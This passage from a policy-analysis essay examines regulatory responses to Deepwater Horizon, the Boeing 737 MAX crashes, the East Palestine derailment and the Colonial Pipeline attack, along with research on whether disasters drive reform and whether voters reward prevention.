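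Carrigan places more of the blame on politicians and voters who wanted more oil. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, which led to record lease sales. The agency's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings on regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009, which was mostly about drilling on land. Three weeks before the blowout, Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling, and two days after that announcement he said that modern rigs "generally don't cause spills". *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the agency's Gulf office approved permits quickly because members of Congress from the region expected it to.

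Carrigan argues that the break-up changed little. BOEM and BSEE kept the same computer system and the same New Orleans office, where a senior official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to solve problems together. A task force identified 49 matters on which the two bureaus still depended on each other. He calls the reform symbolic but sees an advantage in that, because the public's concern about drilling soon faded and a reform with few practical effects left the government free to return to its earlier priorities.

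The separation between revenue collectors in Colorado and safety inspectors in the Gulf shows that the collectors had little influence over the inspectors. But the staff who leased the seabed worked closely with the inspectors, in one programme under the same managers, so leasing is the more plausible source of a conflict. The lack of hearings is also ambiguous, because a Congress that wanted more drilling had little reason to ask whether its regulator was too lenient.

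Political pressure and mixed duties may also have worked together. An agency that both leases and inspects can please politicians by hurrying permits, while one that only inspects gets no credit for production. But the same politicians would still set the inspectors' budget. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that Carrigan himself found American agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average, though he thought difficulty coordinating their tasks might explain this. And if the two bureaus went on working as one, their record is weak evidence of what a real separation would achieve.

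Carrigan is convincing about the royalty scandals, which had almost nothing to do with the blowout, but less convincing about leasing. Interior has since reversed that part of the split.

### The merger of 2026

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration, but the revenue office remains separate. By November the new agency had held its first sale of a seabed mining lease, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

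In the Department of the Interior order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum wrote that reviews of the disaster had traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, not to how MMS was organised. He also complained of duplicated management and computer systems. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said the merger came from a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency, not from oil industry pressure.

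Two days before the order, four Democrats asked the auditors at GAO to examine the plan. In their letter, published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), they wrote that about 95 percent of American offshore oil now comes from deep water, and that Interior had given little detail on how a merger would strengthen safety enforcement. The administration had also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman). When reporters asked other members of Congress about the merger in April, some appeared not to have heard of it.

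Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus but kept revenue separate from regulation, the separation that Carrigan's evidence suggests mattered least. If the bureaus had been working as one office all along, the merger may change little. But inspectors no longer have a director whose only job is safety, which could matter when leasing and enforcement compete for a smaller staff. Salazar had created the bureaus by order, so Burgum needed only another order to merge them. A statute like the bill the House passed in 2010 would have made the merger harder.

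### The safety rules

A month after the break-up began, Interior issued two notices that required companies to test their drilling equipment more thoroughly and to plan for a worst-case blowout. The judge who had blocked the moratorium struck down the first notice in October 2010 because Interior had not asked for public comment. By then Interior had put most of the notice's contents into an emergency rule.

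The next day it published a rule that had been in development for much longer. It required every operator to have a safety management system, a written programme for identifying hazards, controlling changes to a plan and auditing the results. MMS had been developing the idea with the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, since the early 1990s, and had begun work on a rule in 2006. Its proposal of June 2009 covered only four parts of the API's voluntary standard, but BP and other companies objected even to that because they preferred to keep the programmes voluntary. The final rule made the whole standard compulsory. An addition in 2013 gave every worker on a rig the authority to stop dangerous work and required independent auditors.

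The rule that dealt most directly with the blowout, the well-control rule, came six years later, in April 2016. As a last resort, a blowout preventer uses blades called shear rams to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. On the Deepwater Horizon the pipe had buckled, so part of it lay outside the blades and they could not close fully. Among many other changes, the rule required preventers on the seabed to have two sets of shear rams. Each administration since then has revised the rule or proposed to.

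| Date | Administration | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Obama | Stricter requirements for preventers, well design, cementing and real-time monitoring |
| May 2019 | Trump | Most of the rule kept; some requirements on cementing, monitoring and containment relaxed |
| August 2023 | Biden | Preventers must always be able to seal the well at the highest expected pressure; companies must begin investigating equipment failures within 90 days and report them to the government |
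| February 2026 (proposed) | Trump | 120 days to begin an investigation; no separate report to the government if it has chosen an outside body to collect the data |

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) notes reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from parts of the 2016 rule before it published the 2019 revision. The API praised the revision, while environmental groups sued over it. Under President Biden, BSEE said the 2019 version had weakened certain safety provisions, but also concluded that much of it helped keep drilling safe.

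The 2026 proposal is minor and would save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years, according to the economic analysis in the Federal Register (2026). The 2023 rule was still in force in July 2026, when Burgum confirmed that the merger left all existing regulations in place. Most of the well-control reforms therefore remain in force, although the agency that wrote them no longer exists.

The rules on cleaning up a spill have changed much less. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) found that the regulations for companies' spill-response plans still dated from 1997. BSEE began trying to update them soon after its creation in 2011, but as of May 2026 a proposal to add the lessons of Deepwater Horizon had stalled inside Interior. The bureau had also met its target for unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years. Leaving the response-plan regulations unchanged required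 no new law, and few people outside the agency would have noticed.

### The containment company and the safety centre

BP needed 87 days to stop the leak, partly because nobody had suitable equipment ready for a blowout a mile under water. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend $1 billion on a system to cap such a well and collect the oil, and formed the Marine Well Containment Company to run it. They hoped this would persuade the Interior Department to let deep-water drilling resume. Noble Energy received the first deep-water permit after the moratorium by showing that it could use a capping system from a rival group of firms.

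The industry did less about prevention. The national commission had recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, and warned that the API should not run it, because the API was the industry's main lobbyist. In March 2011 the API announced a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The centre helped companies with the management systems that the government now required, and certified the auditors whom the companies hired to check them, whereas INPO inspects plants with its own teams.

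INPO may also have been hard to copy. Nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so they could share information without helping a competitor. Oil companies bid against one another for leases and guard their drilling methods. But competition does not explain why the centre had to be part of a lobbying organisation. The government required a containment system before companies could resume drilling, but never required them to set up an independent institute.

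### What each view explains

The management-system rule is the best evidence here that prepared proposals matter. Interior could issue it within six months because its staff had been writing it since 2006 and the companies' objections no longer stopped it after the blowout. Congress also had several draft bills to reorganise MMS, but nobody used them in their original form because they solved a different problem.

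The oil industry had more success in Congress than with the Interior Department. It kept its liability limit and avoided a new statute, but could not prevent the moratorium or the compulsory management systems. Under Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, companies should have gained more from changes to the rules once public attention faded. They did in 2019, but the 2023 revision went against them, although few people outside the industry were paying attention. The party in the White House predicts the revisions better than public attention does.

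Drilling resumed when the technology to cap a deep well became available, because Interior wanted proof that companies could do it. But much of the capping equipment did not exist before the spill, and companies built it because the government had stopped them from drilling. As with CFCs, companies faced losing business before they had a finished product.

The rewriting of Rahall's bill is unusually good evidence that framing affects policy, because the remedy was reversed within a year while the bill, its sponsor and the agency stayed the same. The evidence is imperfect because Salazar had already ordered the break-up when the House acted, and members may have gone along with a decision they could not easily oppose during the spill. Blaming the regulator's conflict of interest also gave Obama a reform he could begin immediately and at little cost. That explanation had much less influence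 in 2026, when Burgum could blame the companies instead and few people objected.

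## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The offshore drilling regulator also promoted production. In aviation, the manufacturer's employees did much of the regulator's work, and three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress told the regulator to let them do more of it.

### Delegated certification and the law of October 2018

Before airlines can fly a new design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that it meets federal safety standards. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's employees carry out some of the tests and approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. The practice dates from the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA began authorising whole companies to organise this work. After that, Boeing rather than the FAA chose the engineers who did it. Boeing had about 1,000 people doing this work in 2015. The FAA office that mainly oversees Boeing had about 40 staff in 2021,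 according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021).

Supporters of delegation argued that the FAA had too few people and should assign them to the most important work. In 2015 the head of Boeing's airliner business complained to Congress about the time the FAA spent on seats, lavatories and galleys, and said it should concentrate on new technology. The safety record seemed to support their case, since no passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2009 and 2018. The union for FAA inspectors objected that delegation had gone too far. By then company employees were doing more than 90 percent of certification work, and FAA officials had privately warned legislators about losing more authority, according to Claims Journal (2019).

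On October 5, 2018, President Trump signed a law renewing the FAA's powers. The law required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's approved manual, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The FAA could limit a company's authority only if an inspection or investigation showed that safety and the public interest required it, and then had to help the company regain full authority. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that Boeing spent $15 million on federal lobbying in 2018 and hired outside lobbyists to work on delegation.

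The 2018 law cannot have caused the crashes, because the FAA had already approved the MAX in March 2017 under the 2005 rules and a 2012 law that also encouraged delegation. But it shows what Congress wanted just before the disaster.

### A system that relied on one sensor

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat farther forward and changed how the aircraft handled in some extreme manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that swivels the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Two vanes on the fuselage measure the angle at which air meets the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that vane falsely indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed again.

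MCAS activated more than 20 times before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. It activated four times in six minutes before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

Seattle Times articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes (*Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*, 2020) reported several flaws in Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS. In it, Boeing stated that one activation could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of just under 5. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but FAA engineers said they had not known about the higher figure. The analysis also did not account for repeated activations, although two uncorrected activations at the new limit were enough to push the tail as far as it would go.

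Even the analysis's own hazard rating did not support using one sensor. The analysis rated an MCAS failure during an extreme manoeuvre as "hazardous". The chance of a failure with that rating must be below one in 10 million, and designers typically meet that standard by using at least two separate sensors.

MCAS was new and could move a critical control, so it was the kind of system supporters of delegation had wanted the FAA to concentrate on. But in September 2016, six months after Boeing redesigned MCAS, the FAA delegated to Boeing the certification of the flight control computer that ran MCAS.

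### Pilot error as the first explanation

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that referred pilots to an existing checklist for a tail that moves by itself. Under that checklist, pilots cut the power that moves the tail. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive to the same effect. Neither document mentioned MCAS, which Boeing had also left out of the pilots' manuals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA had removed a reference to MCAS from its draft of the directive.

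The account that blamed the pilots had some basis. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier, used the switches and landed safely. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016. Elias adds that foreign airlines can employ co-pilots with as few as 240 hours of flying experience, while US airlines require 1,500.

But the crew that landed safely had help from a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit and recognised the problem. Both pilots on the flight that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, without allowing for several alarms going off at once. A researcher at the University of North Dakota had concluded in 2016 that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities.

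The FAA had its own evidence that a checklist was not enough. In late November 2018, its analysts estimated that without a software fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime. The expected death rate was 2.68 per million flight hours, about 27 times the FAA's limit of one per 10 million. The FAA decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS, but that the checklist would keep the risk acceptable until July 2019. The public first learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

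### The second crash and the groundings

The second crash did more than any document to discredit the pilot-error account. American pilots had praised Ethiopian Airlines' training. Three months before the crash, the FAA had also extended its checklist directive to MAX aircraft worldwide, which should have prevented the crash if the directive was an adequate remedy.

China grounded the MAX the next day. By March 12 Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had done the same. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said that the agency had found no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no other country had supplied data to justify it.

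On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed FAA officials overlaid tracks of the two flights, which were very similar. A part from the Ethiopian wreckage also showed that the wing flaps had been retracted, the position in which MCAS can activate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told House investigators that he then went straight to Elwell and said they had to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at three o'clock that afternoon.

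Bahrami's account implies that data, not foreign pressure, changed the FAA's mind, though the timing fits either explanation. The foreign groundings still mattered, because American airlines operated only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service, so other governments could stop most of the fleet without the FAA. Those governments also broke with the usual practice of relying on the regulator in the manufacturer's country. After that, the FAA could no longer decide alone when the MAX would fly again. It cleared the aircraft in November 2020, but Canada and the European Union waited until January 2021, and China had still not cleared it in July 2021.

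### A faulty design, and a regulator too close to Boeing

The Seattle Times published its account of the safety analysis a week after the second crash. Its reporter had raised the details with Boeing and the FAA before that crash, so the criticism was not just hindsight. House investigators later found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2016 what would happen if MCAS received faulty sensor data. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. By 2020 there was little serious doubt that the design was faulty and that Boeing had withheld information about it.

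It was harder to establish whether the FAA had been too close to Boeing. FAA engineers told the Seattle Times that their managers had pressed them to delegate more of the work and approve the results quickly. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that the FAA was a victim of regulatory capture.

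The survey shows that employees felt pressure, but it does not show that the pressure affected the approval of MCAS. The Boeing engineers who described such pressure to the Seattle Times had not worked on MCAS. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and effective, though it wanted delegated staff to be more independent. The committee also thought that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made the plane safer.

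Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations, and a draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash reached the same conclusion. The House staff replied that if an aircraft could comply and still crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. This was an effective argument for a new law because it did not require proof that anyone had violated existing regulations.

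### The reform law of December 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a huge year-end bill that also contained COVID relief, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes. Trump signed it on December 27, 2020, 21 months after the second crash.

Several inquiries had reported by then, including the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The account of the requirements below is based on Elias and *Division V*, a summary from Senator Cantwell's office.

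| Subject | What the law requires | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated staff | The FAA approves or rejects each person a company nominates and assigns advisers to them; managers who harass them face fines | The FAA's older system, in which it approved such engineers itself; the international panel's concern about undue pressure |
| Safety-critical systems | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command, or face fines of up to $1 million | The international panel's advice that the FAA should learn more about design changes and the assumptions behind them |
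| Assumptions about pilots | The FAA must check these before delegating critical systems; pilots with varied experience, from foreign and American airlines, must take part in evaluations | NTSB recommendations of September 2019; the Transportation Secretary's committee |
| Whistleblowers | Employees of manufacturers and their suppliers gain protection from retaliation | Existing protection for airline employees |
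| Crew alerting | From December 27, 2022, the FAA may not approve a new airliner type without a central system that helps pilots rank and respond to warnings | NTSB recommendations of September 2019; systems already on Boeing's other airliners |
| Safety management | Manufacturers must have a formal programme for finding and reducing risks, with confidential reporting by employees | An international standard, and an FAA rule begun in 2014 but never proposed |

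Most of these sources date from after the first crash, so they show that Congress drew on the inquiries rather than on drafts it already had. The main exception is the clause on safety management, which, like the offshore drilling rule of 2010, made compulsory something the regulator had been working on for years. The clause on delegated staff is a partial exception because it restored an earlier practice.

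Congress also removed the words "delegate fully" from the 2018 law. It did not end delegation, which would have required the FAA to hire a very large number of engineers. It authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit technical staff. It also ordered a study of whether to limit how long a manufacturer could keep updating an old design such as the 737, but did not set a limit.

### How Congress lifted the crew-alerting deadline

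Boeing had expected the FAA to approve two more versions, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, before the December 27, 2022, deadline. By that summer, the MAX 10 was clearly going to miss it, and the MAX 7 might miss it too. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not help.

Boeing's best argument was that airlines would fly the new versions alongside hundreds of older MAX aircraft, and pilots who moved between different warning systems might make mistakes in an emergency. Supporters also pointed out that the deadline depended on when the FAA finished its paperwork, not on any difference in risk between the versions.

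Relatives of the victims and the union representing American Airlines' pilots opposed an exemption. Confusing alarms had contributed to both crashes, and Boeing had fitted better alerting systems to its other airliners since the early 1980s. One argument for an exemption was that it would keep cockpits alike, but Boeing had sold the MAX partly on its similarity to older 737s, which saved airlines the cost of simulator training, and this was one reason pilots knew so little about MCAS.

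In late December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for both models, again in a year-end spending bill. In return it required two improvements proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell: a further check on the angle-of-attack readings, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines would have to fit these to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's approval.

The compromise was better than a simple exemption because the improvements would eventually reach the MAX 8, the model that crashed, for which the original deadline would have done nothing. But the retrofit was tied to the MAX 10's approval, so every delay to the new model also delayed a safety improvement to the old ones.

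### The door-plug blowout

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Nobody died, and the pilots landed safely. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal.

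Because this failure had nothing to do with design approval, it is a useful check on whether the 2020 reform had changed how Boeing built aircraft as well as how it got them certified.

Congress had heard about problems in Boeing's Renton factory. Ed Pierson, a manager there, had urged the company's leaders in the summer of 2018 to pause production because he thought the pace was endangering safety. The House committee devoted a chapter of its report to production pressure, although neither it nor Pierson had evidence linking factory problems to the crashes. Most of the 2020 law nevertheless dealt with certification.

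A few clauses did apply to factories, but the FAA was slow to carry them out. The law gave the agency 30 days to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, but it took two years. The panel reported in February 2024, after the blowout, that senior managers and other employees had very different views of that culture. The final rule on safety management, due in early 2023, came out in April 2024 and gave manufacturers three more years to comply. This second delay may not have mattered much, since Boeing already had a voluntary programme. The blowout is therefore stronger evidence that the reform had not taken effect in factories than that its clauses could not have worked there.

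In June 2025 the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers adequately. It also criticised the FAA's inspections for not dealing effectively with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, had told senators a year earlier that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork.

### The production cap and its easing

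Whitaker grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. On January 24, 2024, he barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month, and the FAA put more inspectors in the factories. The FAA did not need a new statute for this because it already had power over a manufacturer's permission to produce aircraft.

The cap threatened Boeing's revenue directly, unlike the fines in the 2020 law, but for more than a year it probably did little to limit production. Boeing built far fewer than 38 planes a month for much of 2024 because of quality problems and then a strike of more than seven weeks. It reached the limit only in the spring of 2025.

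The FAA relaxed its controls that autumn. In September it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some MAX aircraft, a practice it had stopped in 2019. Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. In October the FAA raised the cap on MAX production to 42 a month. These arrangements were still in place at the start of 2026. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still awaiting approval then, so the three years allowed for the retrofit had not yet started.

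The case for easing was that Boeing's production had become steadier and that FAA inspectors would still be in the factories. But in the same month that the FAA restored some of Boeing's certification powers, it proposed to fine the company $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the blowout. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the agency to approve a MAX that the colleague thought did not meet the standards. Congress had prohibited this kind of interference in 2020.

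### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only person prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot.

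The door plug blew out in January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department was due to end. That May the department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. Under the Trump administration, the department then made a new agreement that required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion but not to plead guilty. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that the agreement served the public interest.

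### How well the four views fit

In October 2018, the proposal most ready for use called for more delegation, and Congress had just enacted it. The crashes led Congress to reverse that policy, so existing proposals explain only parts of the 2020 law, mainly those on safety management and the return to FAA approval of delegated staff.

Boeing's influence rose and fell much as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. The company got what it wanted on delegation when few voters were following the subject, lost in 2020, and won its exemption in 2022. However, the exemption was front-page news in the business press and victims' families campaigned against it, so inattention is not the whole explanation. Boeing could also threaten to cancel an aircraft that many jobs depended on. Delegation may have survived less because of lobbying than because the FAA lacked the staff to do the work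 itself.

Boeing could reprogram MCAS to compare both sensors, which made it possible to return the MAX to service instead of scrapping it. But crew-alerting equipment had existed for about forty years, and Congress still exempted two new models from having it, which is evidence that available technology does not decide the policy response.

Changing beliefs about the cause best explain the change in policy. While officials blamed the Lion Air crew, their immediate remedy was a reminder about a checklist. After the second crash undermined that explanation, they grounded the aircraft, and Congress repealed its own instruction to delegate. Beliefs changed partly because the second aircraft had crashed in the same way and the evidence from the wreckage was hard to dispute. The new explanation also seems to have limited the reform. Congress blamed the crashes on how the FAA approved designs and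 paid much less attention to the factory, where the next failure began.

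## How often disasters change policy, and whether the change lasts

Famous cases make disasters seem to change policy more often than they do, because disasters that lead to little are easier to forget. People remember the 737 MAX crashes partly because a worldwide grounding, a new law and a criminal case followed them.

### East Palestine and Colonial Pipeline

On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train at East Palestine, Ohio, and 38 cars derailed. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that 11 of them carried hazardous materials. Days later, local officials decided to release and burn the toxic contents of five tank cars, and the fire sent a dark cloud over the town. Nobody died, but people around the world saw the pictures.

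Within a month, Ohio's two senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican JD Vance, sponsored a rail safety bill. It cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on May 10, 2023, and then stalled. In a 2025 letter published by the committee, Senator Maria Cantwell counted only seven Republicans who had publicly supported it, which left it two votes short of overcoming a filibuster. A third version, introduced in February 2026, would require trackside equipment that detects faults in passing trains, stricter standards for more hazardous materials, and crews of at least two people, according to Trains' *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act* (2026).

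In May 2026 President Trump backed the rail safety bill while seeking union support for the midterm elections. A House committee then added it to a large highway bill by 54 votes to 11 (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). By late June the highway bill had stalled, partly over how to pay for roads (Bloomberg Government, *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing*, 2026). In July the transportation secretary asked the Senate to attach the rail measure to a short extension of existing highway programmes. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired one of the committees involved, leaned against doing so (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). As of November 21 the rail bill was still pending, and Cantwell, who was preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, considered it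 a priority (Datoc and Sivak, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*, 2026).

The Association of American Railroads (2026) objects that many of the bill's mandates have nothing to do with what caused the derailment. It has a point about crew size, because the train at East Palestine had three people on board. The objection is weaker for detectors, because the train had passed one that recorded a rising bearing temperature, but the reading was too low to set off an alarm.

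Policy changed much faster after the Colonial Pipeline attack. On May 7, 2021, the company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, because criminals had broken into its computers and demanded a ransom. It paid about $4.4 million. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and panic buying emptied thousands of filling stations. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, had relied on voluntary guidelines. On May 27 it ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks within 12 hours and to name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. A second directive in July required specific defences.

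Neither event killed anyone. The rail bill followed a well-known disaster and had sponsors from both parties and a president's support, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate. TSA, by contrast, already had the power to issue security directives without asking for public comment. The NRC in 1979 and the FAA in 2024 could also act quickly under existing powers.

Whether the East Palestine derailment changed policy depends on what counts as a change. Congress passed no law in response, but the large freight railroads promised to install about 1,000 more detectors. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration also required two-person crews on most trains, but it had proposed that rule in 2022, before the derailment, so the derailment probably didn't cause it.

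### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because the result of interest occurred. Someone who studies only disasters that led to laws cannot learn how often disasters lead to laws. They may also mistake a common condition for a cause of those laws.

Suppose that a country has 200 serious accidents over several decades, and that 20 of them lead to a law.

| | Law followed | No law followed | Share followed by a law |
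|---|---|---|---|
| A draft already existed | 18 | 160 | 10 percent |
| No draft existed | 2 | 20 | 9 percent |

In this invented table, earlier drafts made almost no difference, because they were just as common when no law passed (the second column). A historian who reads only about the 20 laws that did pass will find a draft behind 18 of them, and may conclude that drafts are close to essential. Nobody has a real table like this for technological disasters, so the drafts behind the Oil Pollution Act and the consumer finance bureau cannot show how much a draft improves the odds.

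A better method is to start with a list of disasters chosen by the harm they did, follow each for the same number of years, and decide beforehand what counts as a response. The number of years matters because East Palestine would count as a failure after three, though the bill could still pass in 2027. The researcher also has to compare the results with quiet periods, since legislatures pass safety laws then too.

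The closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, by Wiener and his co-authors, quotes an earlier complaint that the link between crises and regulation "remains virtually unexamined". It suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. Even these examples are arguable, because Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency in 2006 in response to Katrina.

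### Studies that compare many disasters

Birkland used news coverage and congressional hearings to compare the politics of oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. His main finding was that the type of disaster matters because each type has different people ready to use it. The contrast between Three Mile Island and oil spills is one example.

An organised community of seismologists and engineers wanted earthquake research and better building standards. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977, citing earlier earthquakes in Alaska and California. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress did not set up a similar programme for windstorms until 2004. Birkland compared only four types of disaster, so he could not separate the effect of organised experts from other differences, such as how often each hazard occurs. His comparison is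 also mainly about policy agendas, so it is weaker evidence about which laws pass.

A much larger study looked for a direct link between disasters and policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, covered 85 countries that had joined a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). For each country the researchers calculated two quantities:

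policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011

exposure = average harm in 2007–2011 ÷ the country's long-term average

The researchers measured harm in four ways: deaths, people affected, economic losses and the number of events. An exposure above 1 means the country had suffered more than usual. The correlation between exposure and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, whereas countries with high exposure should have improved more if disasters drive reform. The correlation stayed that way when the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and type of hazard.

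About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, whether or not natural hazards had affected more of their people than usual. A case study of a randomly chosen country that found better policy after a flood would therefore often be describing progress that was happening anyway. Swaziland improved the most, by 1.55 points, although hazards had affected fewer of its people than usual.

Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85, while Japan's did not change, even though the period included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and took every reactor offline, but a scorecard for natural hazards was not designed to record either change. An unchanged score therefore does not mean that a government did nothing.

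The scores have other weaknesses. Officials graded their own countries, though they had little to gain by exaggerating because no money depended on the result. The exposure measure can also make modest harm look severe. Because Australia's usual toll was low, it scored 2.94 for deaths even though storms and floods killed only 21 people. The study is good evidence that reform does not generally increase with exposure to disasters, but it is weaker evidence about rare events that shock a whole country.

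### Why voters reward relief

If disasters often fail to produce prevention, voters may be part of the reason. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in American counties. They estimated roughly this equation:

president's party's vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

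The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national trends such as the state of the economy. This leaves a test of whether a county voted differently after it received more money than usual.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but showed no response to preparedness spending. When the researchers left out one election at a time, the coefficient on preparedness spending stayed between −0.19 and 0.01 and was never statistically distinguishable from zero.

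Preparedness spending nevertheless seemed to reduce damage. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles was associated with 0.11 to 0.13 percent less damage later. The savings were large relative to the spending, because damage averaged $16.5 billion a year and the federal government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of damage in the long run. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, about $16 for every dollar it spent on preparedness.

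The figure of $15 is an average for a period when spending was very low, and returns would probably fall if the government spent much more. A 2005 study cited in Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation, meaning measures that limit future damage, brings four dollars in benefits. Either figure would justify more prevention. The finding about votes is less certain, because presidents have some choice over where relief goes and may send it where it helps them most.

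Healy and Malhotra suggest several explanations but do not test which is right. Relief is often a payment to an individual, while a flood barrier protects everyone. People also see relief immediately, whereas a barrier may not prevent a flood until after the president who paid for it has left office. Even then, people do not see the flood it prevented.

### How far the results carry over

Prevented disasters are at least as hard to see when the hazard is technological. Passengers cannot tell which flights a better cockpit warning saved. Politicians can therefore expect little thanks for strengthening an inspection agency, and may face little blame for cutting its budget later.

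Other parts of these findings apply less well to technological disasters. Taxpayers bear much of the cost of flood protection, but a safety rule puts most of the cost on an industry, at least at first, so voters may support it more readily. After a reactor accident or an oil spill, people can also blame an operator and a regulator, and officials can often change the system that failed. These differences should make reform more likely after technological disasters than after natural ones, although the industry involved may lobby against it. Nohrstedt and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt that harm alone produces reform, but they don't estimate how often technological disasters lead to it.

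### The conclusions of *Policy Shock*

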